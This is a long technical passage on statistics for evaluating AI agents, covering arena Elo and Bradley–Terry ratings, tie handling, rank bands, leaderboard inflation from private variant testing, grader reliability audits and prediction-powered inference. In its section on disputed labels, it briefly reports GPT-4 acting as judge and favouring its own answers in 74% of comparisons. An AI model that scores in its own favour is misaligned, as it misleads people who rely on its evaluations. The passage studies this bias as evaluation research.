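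Leaderboards usually convert strengths to Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A's lead over B is then 70 points, with a 95% interval of about ±70, so 100 votes barely show that A is better. A's lead over C is 141 points, with a wider interval of ±98 because it combines the uncertainty of both pairings.

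*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) gives a general rule for two agents that are compared only with each other. After n votes, the interval extends at least 681/√n points either side, which is 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000. Kovuru and Jannu work for the operator of CoArena, where people submit computer tasks, two agents attempt each one at the same time, and a judge who doesn't know which agent is which picks the better result. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it is useful as a guide to methods but not as evidence about any agent.

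The votes must also link each agent to every other through a chain of wins and a chain of losses, or some strengths won't have finite values. If two groups of agents never meet, the votes can't show how far apart the groups are, and an agent that has never lost gets an infinite rating. Arenas avoid this by adding a penalty that pulls extreme strengths towards the average, but the penalty then largely determines a new agent's rating. If an agent won all ten of its comparisons with a single opponent, CoArena's penalty would put it about 1,360 points ahead, while the heavier penalty in DSArena, an arena for data-analysis agents, would put it about 460 points ahead. Kovuru and Jannu sensibly withhold an agent's fitted rating until the agent has 30 comparisons.

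### When one strength per agent is not enough

Suppose another 100 votes compare A with C directly, and A wins only 45 instead of the predicted 69. If the model were right, a mismatch this large would occur by chance only about once in 250 times. So probably no set of three strengths describes these agents well.

The software will still produce a ranking. It puts A 12 points above B and B 12 points above C, which implies that A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 53% of the time. The actual rates were 60%, 60% and 45%. The ranking also depends on how often each pair met. If A and C meet 1,000 times instead of 100, with every win rate unchanged, the order reverses, with C 13 points above B and B 13 points above A. When the rating model fits, changing the mix of pairings makes some ratings more precise and others less so, but it doesn't systematically favour any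 agent.

Careful raters can produce a circle like this. It happens if a third of them rank the agents A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one. A circle can also appear because different pairs met on different tasks. Readers could spot either problem if leaderboards published each pair's actual win rate next to the one the ranking model predicts.

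### Ties and "both bad"

The basic model has no place for a tie. As Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Chatbot Arena counts each decisive vote as two matches and each tie as one win and one loss. This gives the same ratings as half a win for each side. The alternative is to drop ties, which can make a large difference:

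| Votes for A, votes for B, neither | A's lead with half-wins | A's lead with "neither" dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 35 points | 44 points |
| 6, 4, 90 | 7 points | 70 points |
| 30, 10, 60 | 70 points | 191 points |

The way ties are counted can reorder a leaderboard. Suppose two agents each have 100 comparisons with the same opponent. The first wins 30, loses 20 and ties 50, while the second wins 57 and loses 43. The first agent leads by 21 Elo points if ties are dropped, but the second leads by 14 if each tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

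Half-wins also affect the interval. In the second row of the table, the usual formula treats all 100 votes as wins or losses and gives a margin of ±68 points. Resampling the actual votes gives about ±22, because 90 ties are strong evidence that the agents are close. A model with an extra parameter for the tie rate can use this evidence directly. Kovuru and Jannu consider the extra parameter worthwhile when ties are common enough to estimate it, though they use half-wins themselves.

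CoArena records "both bad" votes separately from ties but scores them the same way, even though they are different judgements. If the 60 votes in the third row were all "both bad", readers could not tell from the ratings that both agents had failed on most of the tasks. Two poor agents can have the same gap in Elo points as two excellent ones, so a leaderboard that offers a "both bad" option should also publish how often each agent receives it.

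### Why Elo ratings depend on the order of votes

A chess federation updates ratings after each game, and some arenas do the same after each vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result comes from the current ratings, and K scales the rating change after each vote. This makes recent votes count for more than older ones. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each wins five of their ten comparisons. A finishes 50 points behind B if it wins the first five, and 50 points ahead if it wins the last five.

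That makes some sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of an agent normally doesn't. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once gives a gap of zero in either case. It also lets an arena remove a bad vote later and recalculate every rating. CoArena is designed to show judges the running Elo rating, because they can see it move when they vote, but to refit the model to all the votes for the published leaderboard.

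### Two arenas for agents

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people over four months. A user uploads data, describes the analysis they want and picks one of twelve models. The platform adds a second model, runs both with the same agent software, and shows the two reports in random order without naming the models. The user must then choose one report, with no option for a tie.

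| Model | Comparisons | Win rate | Rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 366 | 88.5% | 1,858 (1,813 to 1,913) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 551 | 78.6% | 1,725 (1,683 to 1,768) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 147 | 71.4% | 1,640 (1,571 to 1,713) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 102 | 67.6% | 1,604 (1,537 to 1,683) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 476 | 50.0% | 1,481 (1,448 to 1,519) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 106 | 45.3% | 1,465 (1,395 to 1,528) |
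| Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking | 127 | 46.5% | 1,463 (1,401 to 1,525) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 465 | 43.4% | 1,438 (1,404 to 1,473) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 449 | 38.1% | 1,411 (1,373 to 1,444) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 463 | 38.9% | 1,400 (1,361 to 1,434) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 527 | 31.5% | 1,350 (1,312 to 1,386) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 297 | 14.5% | 1,164 (1,107 to 1,213) |

Claude Opus 5 is clearly in first place, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The interval for that lead is 73 to 196 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 60% to 76% in direct comparisons between the two. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks above Opus 4.6-Thinking despite a lower win rate, because the ratings adjust for the opponents each model faced. But those two are only 2 points apart and their intervals are more than 120 points wide, so their order is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

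The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals indicate. Sun and colleagues resampled votes rather than voters, although the average voter cast 2.6 votes and some may have cast many more. Users also chose which model to use, and if they tended to pick Claude for the kinds of analysis it does best, the comparisons would favour it. Each comparison has only one vote, from the person who asked for the work. That person is well placed to know what they wanted, but we can't tell from the votes whether anyone else would have agreed.

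The leaderboard doesn't adjust for how the reports look. In a separate analysis, Sun and colleagues modelled votes using screen position and nine features of the agents' work, as well as the difference in strength. A report with more figures than its rival (by one standard deviation of that difference, on a log scale) had 1.68 times the odds of winning. This is equivalent to about 90 Elo points, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard. More tables and longer running times were associated with winning nearly as strongly. Longer text had no clear association with winning once the model included the other features.

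Figures may be part of what makes an analysis useful, so removing their effect from the ranking wouldn't necessarily make it fairer. But users may also favor reports with better figures over more correct ones. In 37 comparisons, three language model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct, and users chose the more correct report in only 15. The sample is small, and only the models judged correctness.

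The ranking also changes with the reasons users give for their votes. GPT-5.6 Sol came first among votes that cited accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts. The overall order therefore depends partly on how many DSArena users care about each quality, and a company that mostly needs correct figures might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranks second overall.

In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), people play two browser games that different coding agents built from the same specification, then vote. They can prefer either game, call a tie or say both are bad, and the last two options count as half a win for each agent. Instead of Elo points, the arena reports each agent's predicted win rate against an average opponent.

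| Agent's model | Score on functional tests | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 27.4% | 25.9% |

Bai and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They don't report how many people voted, how often the voters agreed or how wide the intervals are, although they say in their appendix that a completed study must disclose vote counts and uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 did equally well on the functional tests, but the gap between them in the votes is so large that about 17 independent comparisons for each would probably be enough to detect it. The order of the bottom two is much less certain, because detecting the 3-point difference in their actual win rates would take roughly 3,000 comparisons each.

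Bai and colleagues also give more weight to votes on pairs that the arena rarely showed. This weighting only adds noise if a single strength per agent fits the votes. Otherwise, it keeps the most frequent pairing from dominating the ranking, as the A–C pairing did when its votes rose to 1,000.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

The best-documented problems with how an arena is run concern Chatbot Arena, but an arena for agents could have all of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper found that some companies had tested many unreleased models there and that the arena published a score only for the version each company released. Meta had tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

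Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21 points. With intervals that wide, the highest score among 27 identical entries would be about 21 points too high on average.

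Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores had overlapping intervals and so differed by no more than expected. This is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the objection that a company can pick whichever score came out higher by chance. Simon Willison, a software developer, made a similar complaint about Arena's first response on social media. He added that hiding the other scores denies the public useful information about how well a company is doing.

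The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives two different figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the variants are equally good, since a simple calculation for that case gives about 14 points.

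Gains can be larger if the variants really differ. Arena considers these gains legitimate because testing has helped the company find a better model. But the company may only have found the model that Arena's voters like best, and someone buying an agent may have different tasks and tastes.

Arena also points out that the inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. If a company chose a variant based on 2,000 votes, another 2,000 will halve the inflation. If the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to mark the score as provisional until the new votes arrived. Leaving the votes used to choose the variant out of the published score would remove the inflation entirely.

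Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. A model with fewer votes has a wider interval, which is fairly harmless if the leaderboard displays it. The larger risk is that heavy sampling of some pairings can change the order when one strength per model doesn't fit the votes, as with A and C.

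Retiring models causes a related problem, because their old votes still affect every model's rating but come from a time when visitors asked for different things. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change in the type of task, retiring one model halfway through moved all four to different ranks. If too many models disappear, the remaining votes may also fail to connect the old models with the new ones.

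### How few votes can change the winner

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove from Chatbot Arena to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough, which would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000. They confirmed each reversal by recalculating the ranking, but their search may have missed even smaller sets.

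This mostly means that the top two models were almost exactly level. If two agents have been compared n times and one leads by z standard errors, removing about z√n of its wins will erase the lead. For a barely significant lead, that is about 196 wins after 10,000 votes, or 2% of the votes, and only 0.2% after a million. A lead can therefore be statistically significant even if removing a small percentage of votes would erase it, so the confidence interval is a better guide to whether the lead is due to chance.

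The method is more useful for finding which votes to inspect. If a lead depends on a few votes, and those came from one person or from tasks where an agent's tools had crashed, the operator has good reason to look further.

Rankings from MT-Bench were harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-Bench uses expert raters and carefully written questions. A wider gap between the leading models could also explain it, since their analysis shows that sensitivity depends on the size of the gap.

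### Giving some raters more weight

A standard Bradley–Terry model counts every vote equally, including those from people who click at random. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a version called BBQ that also estimates a reliability q for each rater:

P(rater prefers i to j) = q × P(i beats j) + (1 − q) × ½

In BBQ, a rater follows the ordinary model with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. Researchers fit BBQ in alternating steps, much like the Dawid–Skene model for pass labels. Suppose a rater's q is 0.6 and the ordinary model gives agent A an 80% chance of beating agent B. A vote for A then has a 71% chance of being a real judgement, and a vote for B has a 38% chance, so the vote for B counts for about half as much.

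Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on ratings of chatbots and compressed images. When they repeatedly resampled the data for one set of images with unscreened raters, the top-ranked item stayed first 62% of the time with BBQ and 24% with a similar model that ignores rater reliability. BBQ also correctly ranked the uncompressed original first, while the other models did not. With screened raters, all the models kept the same winner at least 98% of the time, so screening had removed most of the need to correct for rater reliability.

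The main obstacle to using BBQ for agents is that it needs many votes from each rater. The two or three votes from a typical DSArena user would give it almost no information about that user. BBQ also can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual taste, so it will treat some of the careful rater's votes as random.

CoArena tries to avoid penalising judges for their opinions. It reduces the weight of a judge's votes if the judge favours the left-hand side of the screen too often or votes faster than anyone could have read both results, since neither habit is evidence of which agent is better. The weight never falls below a tenth unless the judge fails tasks with known answers, in which case the votes no longer count.

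### Rank bands

A rank doesn't show how close an agent's rating is to those of its neighbours. A few votes can change an agent's rank even when every rating barely moves. Kovuru and Jannu recommend publishing a range of ranks for each agent instead of a single rank. They draw a random rating for each agent from within its margin of error, sort the agents, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of an agent's positions is its rank band.

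Applying this approach to the published DSArena intervals gives sixth-place Claude Opus 4.8 a rank band from about fifth to tenth. Claude Opus 5 stays in first place. The calculation treats the errors in different ratings as independent, which Kovuru and Jannu say tends to make the bands slightly too wide.

Bands are only as reliable as the intervals used to calculate them. If a few people cast most of the votes, the arena has to group votes by voter when calculating intervals, as in any study with few raters. CoArena's rule is to publish such intervals only when there are more judges than agents. Even a correct band leaves out errors that more votes would not fix, such as an unrepresentative mix of tasks or a score chosen from 27 private tests.

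A higher rank can also reflect only a small difference in user preference. On DSArena, GPT-5.6 Terra ranks one place above Claude Opus 4.8, with a lead of 16 points. Even if that lead were exact, users would prefer Terra's report only 52% of the time, so a buyer could reasonably choose between the two on price.

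## Can automatic graders replace human labels, or make a few of them go further?

It can take hundreds or thousands of human labels to tell which of two closely matched agents is better, so many benchmarks use an automatic grader. A developer can use the grader's labels to replace human labels or to supplement a small set of them. Either way, someone first has to find out how often the grader is wrong.

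### Checking a grader against people

Researchers usually check a grader by having people label a sample of trajectories without seeing its verdicts, then counting the matches. Annotators for *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training data for computer-use agents, agreed with its grader on 87 of 100 trajectories (interval 79.0% to 92.2%). *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports 84.0% agreement on 400 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.64.

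These match rates don't show whether the graders passed failed runs or failed successful ones. Rosset and colleagues report both kinds of error for three graders on 106 web trajectories. The last column below is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the fraction of a true gap between two agents' success rates that would remain if the grader had the same error rates on both.

| Grader | Language model | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Share of a gap left |
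|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's grader | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| WebVoyager's grader | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 54% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 61% |

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, did best. But the published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 trajectories were successes, so the true share of successes it wrongly marks as failures could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 54%. With so few successes, a grader that marked every trajectory as a failure would have matched 83% of the labels.

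A grader that does well on one set of tasks may do badly on another. An earlier version of WebVoyager's grader matched human labels on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. The GPT-4o version matched them on 48% of these 106 trajectories.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since its kappa was 0.58 and the annotators' was between 0.53 and 0.57. But the annotators judged each trajectory both before and after reading the grader's reasoning, and the grader's kappa with them rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The 0.58 seems to be based on the later labels, because only about 17% of the labels used to calculate it are successes, while the annotators' agreement figures imply about 39% in the first round. On the first labels, the grader agreed with the annotators much less than they agreed with each other. The later labels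 may be more accurate, if the annotators had missed failures that the grader caught, but they don't show that the grader would agree as well with people who hadn't read its reasoning.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

How often a grader matches human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how often humans agree with each other. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 68.3% of about 55,000 votes from the public chatbot arena LMArena, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). That is close to human performance if two voters agree 70% of the time, but poor if they agree 90% of the time. For GDPval, where both figures exist, the grader's agreement with experts was 5 percentage points lower than the experts' agreement with each other.

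*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on how well a classifier can do. This isn't a strict limit. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two raters will agree on 82% of attempts, but a grader that is always right will match either rater on 90%.

The comparison can also make a mediocre grader look good. In the same model, the majority label from three raters is right 97% of the time, and a fourth person would match it on 88% of attempts. A grader that matches the majority on 85% of attempts is above the 82% agreement between two raters but below the 88% for another person. A fairer test is to set one rater aside and compare both that rater and the grader with the remaining raters.

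A grader can also exceed the usual agreement between humans by copying one group's habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that sort recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. On one dataset they beat the usual agreement between experts, which earlier studies had put at 82% to 88%. The paper's explanation is that a single team had labelled the dataset, so the models could learn that team's judgement. A developer who tunes a grader on labels from a few colleagues likewise risks teaching it their habits.

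### Disputed labels can flatter a grader

Items that people disagree on can make a grader look better than it is. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the majority human label with the majority label from Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between model and human majority |
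|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model does much worse than people on items where people are unanimous, but it makes up for this on disputed items, so it seems to do as well as people overall. Even a random grader gains from disputes. When one person passes an attempt and another fails it, their agreement on it is zero, while a coin toss always matches one of them.

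The table exaggerates the model's weakness on unanimous items, because alpha between people there is 1.00 by definition. A fairer baseline is how often a fifth person agrees when the other four are unanimous. From the shares in the table, that is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.25/5), or 92%. The model matched the label on 89% of unanimous items, so it was only slightly worse than a person. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives 91% for a person, but the model matched only 80%.

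The pattern is less clear for preferences. Elangovan and colleagues compared how GPT-4 and people chose between chatbot answers, for three pairs of models. For two pairs, GPT-4 matched the majority more often when people were unanimous. For the third, it matched 57% of 14 unanimous choices and 76% of 21 disputed ones, but this difference may be due to chance.

The same data show that a grader can match people more often and still give a less accurate win rate. People favoured GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 in 53% of 38 comparisons. GPT-4 as judge favoured itself in 74%, and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured GPT-4 in 45%. GPT-4 matched the human majority more often than Claude did (61% against 50%), but its errors were mostly in its own favour, while Claude's largely cancelled out.

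For this reason, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests directly on a grader's labels, however high its kappa. In one simulation of pass labels, tests on labels from a grader with a kappa of 0.81 found a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For graders that gave scores on a scale, false differences were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a small, steady bias is easier to detect when there is little random error.

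For example, suppose agents A and B both complete half of their tasks, and a grader's only errors are false passes, on 2% of A's attempts and 10% of B's. With 1,000 attempts per agent, the grader is 94% accurate overall but gives B a lead of about 8 points. That lead is highly statistically significant, even though the agents' true pass rates are equal.

### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

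The graders of some well-known benchmarks do much worse than 94%. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review attempts at 496 tasks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks | Official verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database checks and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
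| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks the claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Program checks tool calls and the system's final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the trajectory | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one task, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It had also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. But the official check looked for "1628" in the reply, a total that included the flights the user was cancelling, so the agent failed. (The paper files this flight task under τ²-Bench's retail tasks, which doesn't inspire confidence in its record-keeping.)

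The checks could also be too lenient. When a user asked to return two orders, the agent transferred the conversation to a human without processing either return. The check required the database to stay unchanged, so the agent passed.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a pass rate. On τ²-Bench, the official checks wrongly failed eight attempts and wrongly passed three. Nearly 10% of verdicts were wrong, but the pass rate was only about 4.5 points too low. The audit covered a single agent on each benchmark, so it can't show whether the errors favour some agents over others.

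The experts' labels are hard to assess. Vaghasiya and colleagues resolved disagreements by adjudication but don't report how often the experts agreed beforehand. The review took 89 annotator hours, or about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts reviewed every task, each averaged less than four minutes per task. Labelling and review for *OSReward* took more than 40 minutes per trajectory, though some of its trajectories were very long.

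The team also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. In each run, the agent attempted the tasks again and the grader wrote new criteria, so the results don't separate these two sources of variation. Together, they made the scores about as variable as they could be for so few tasks. If every task independently had a 69% chance of a pass, 23 runs would typically span about 18 points, and these spanned 18.9. One run per agent would be nearly useless for comparing agents a few points apart.

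Vaghasiya and colleagues have a stake in these results because they propose a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas. In Tool-Veritas, a program first checks whether the required changes happened, and a language model then judges only qualities such as clear communication. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 attempts (95.5%), and all 19 errors were successful attempts marked as failures. But its tasks and most of its agents differed from those in the audit, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

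Even with 95.5% agreement with the experts, Tool-Veritas distorted the gap between two agents because its errors were uneven. Out of 70 tasks, the experts passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 and GPT-4o-mini on 64, while Tool-Veritas passed them on 66 and 58, which widened the gap from 3 percentage points to 11. Some of that difference is probably chance, since Tool-Veritas made its fewest and most errors on these two of the six agents.

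### Recorded failures that were really successes

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 public trajectories from five web and desktop benchmarks, all of which the benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts wrong, or 15.3% (interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in the other 7 the task was impossible or broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage of a virtual computer with no battery. Five more of the 150 cases were unclear.

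For an agent with an official pass rate of 30%, correcting the wrongly failed attempts alone would raise the rate by about 7.5 points. The study didn't examine recorded successes, so we don't know how many false passes would offset this. The error rate also varied by benchmark. None of 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in office software, were wrong verdicts. On WebArena, 5 of 23 were, and in all 5 the official checks should have accepted the agent's answer.

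GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged all 150 trajectories. Two groups of people then separately judged 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. The groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures don't estimate human agreement on ordinary trajectories, because the researchers chose mostly difficult cases.

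The two models agreed with each other more often than with people. They gave the same verdict on 139 of the 150 trajectories, and all 11 disagreements were among the 104 that people reviewed. On those 104, the models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while each model agreed with each human group only 76% to 82% of the time. The models probably share some mistakes or apply a standard that people don't. This makes the labels less reliable for the 46 trajectories that no person reviewed, because Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared verdict on those.

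The estimate also depends on who judges. Among the 104 trajectories, one human group found 21 wrong verdicts, the other group and GPT-5.5 each found 14, and Claude found 8. The published interval around 15.3% accounts for random variation in which trajectories the team sampled, but not for these differences between judges.

Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. GPT-5.5 then found 8 successes that had been wrongly marked as failures, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10.

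### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

A grader that is too unreliable to replace people may still help them. Prediction-powered inference averages the grader's verdicts over many unlabelled runs, then uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the grader's average error:

estimate = mean of f over the unlabelled runs + mean of (Y − f) over the labelled runs

Here f is the grader's verdict on a run and Y is the human label. Suppose a grader passes 70% of an agent's 2,000 unlabelled runs. On another 100 runs, people pass 58 and the grader passes 66, so the grader's pass rate is 8 points too high. The corrected pass rate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

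The method works no matter how biased the grader is, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample of all the runs. The grader's average error is then the same in the labelled runs as in the full set, apart from chance, and the second term cancels it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, also tested treating predictions as if they were labels, and the resulting interval missed the true value in every application.

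A poor grader can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = mean of Y + λ × (mean of f over unlabelled runs − mean of f over labelled runs)

With λ = 0, this is just the human average, and with λ = 1, it is the original formula. For n labelled and N unlabelled runs, its variance is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/n + λ²σ_f²/N

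where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the labels and predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them. If there are many more unlabelled runs than labelled ones, the last term is negligible. The best weight is then λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, and substituting it leaves σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Human labels alone would give σ_Y²/n, so the confidence interval shrinks to √(1 − ρ²) of its original width.

| Correlation ρ | Interval narrower by | 100 human labels do the work of |
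|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 4% | 109 |
| 0.45 | 11% | 125 |
| 0.63 | 22% | 166 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 278 |
| 0.90 | 56% | 526 |

Suppose the grader in the example wrongly passed 11 of the 100 labelled runs and wrongly failed 3. Its correlation with the human labels is then about 0.72 and the best weight is 0.71, which gives a pass rate of 60.8%. The margin of error falls from 9.7 points to 6.9.

Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63) and not using a grader below 0.2. By this standard, even the Universal Verifier is borderline. Its published error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.19 with the annotators' first labels and 0.35 with the labels behind its headline kappa. With the grader's help, 100 human labels would therefore be as informative as about 125 alone in the first case and 155 in the second.

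Errors in the human labels also limit how many labels a grader can save. If an agent truly passes half its tasks and raters mislabel 10% of attempts at random, even a perfect grader's results have a correlation of only 0.8 with the raters' labels. Adding that grader to 100 human labels can give an estimate only about as precise as 278 human labels would give alone.

To compare two agents on shared tasks, people should label both agents' attempts at the same randomly chosen tasks. How much the grader reduces the number of human labels needed then depends on how well it predicts the difference between the two attempts at a task. It may predict this difference less well than it predicts single labels, because part of its success on single labels can come from recognising tasks that are easy or hard for both agents.

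### PULSE's narrow intervals

The coding-agent study PULSE uses the weighted formula to compare average star ratings. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest model to predict each session's rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code. Adding its predictions for unrated sessions narrowed the confidence intervals in four comparisons by an average of 39.5%.

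A 39.5% reduction is far more than the model's accuracy should allow. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, which should narrow the intervals by about 4%. A reduction as large as 39.5% would require a correlation of about 0.80.

| Prediction model | Correlation with ratings | Expected narrowing | Reported narrowing in four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 3% | 2.8% to 5.5% |
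| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 4% | 1.0% to 50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4% | 5.5% to 65% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how well the model explained the ratings in each comparison. That seems unlikely to be a sufficient explanation, since narrowing an interval by 65% would require a correlation of 0.94. More likely, the random forest had trained on some of the ratings later used to correct it. Random forests can reproduce their training data closely, so the model would look much more accurate on those sessions than on new ones. Logistic regression is much less able to memorise ratings, and its intervals shrank by about the expected amount. The correlations in the table come from sessions held out of training, which would explain why they are so much lower.

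If so, the intervals are too narrow, and the estimates may also be wrong. A model that has memorised the ratings appears to have almost no error on the rated sessions, so the correction removes almost none of the error in its predictions for the unrated ones.

The narrower intervals also changed some conclusions. When users compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the human ratings alone gave Claude Sonnet 4 a lead of 3.9% (interval −4.0% to 11.8%). With predictions added, the lead was 5.0% (interval 2.0% to 8.1%). The benefit of showing users the agent's plan also became significant only with predictions added. If the intervals had shrunk by only 4%, neither result would be significant, but GPT-5's lower ratings would be.

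A simple remedy is to train the predictor on some of the labels and correct it with the rest. This wastes labels, so *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) divides them into, say, ten groups and trains ten models, each leaving out a different group. It measures each model's error only on the group left out of its training, and averages all ten models' predictions for the unlabelled runs. In its tests, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting the labels once. *CollabEval* (2026) recommends the same approach when no independent predictor is available. Labels used to make informal changes to the grader should also be kept out of the correction. Arawjo counts reading a few disagreements and rewording the grader's instructions as training on those labels.

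### Who leaves a rating?

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that labelled and unlabelled runs are alike. In a planned study, researchers can ensure this by randomly choosing which runs people label. In PULSE, users chose which sessions to rate, and they rated only about 5% of them.

Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features and found one sizeable difference. Users sent more messages in the rated sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.32. A randomly chosen rated session had more user messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. The study's design may partly explain this, because users saw the rating box each time the agent stopped, so longer sessions gave them more chances to respond.

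A difference in length between rated and unrated sessions is fairly easy to correct for. If users rate short sessions half as often as long ones, each rated short session can count twice. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. But weighting works only if whether users rate a session depends on things the researchers have recorded.

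The harder problem is that whether users leave a rating may depend on what that rating would be. Suppose 80% of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 4% of satisfied users leave a rating compared with 9% of dissatisfied ones. The researchers receive 32 good ratings and 18 bad ones, so only 64% of users appear satisfied. If a second agent satisfies only 70% of users, but its dissatisfied users also rate just 4% of the time, it will score 70% and appear better than the first.

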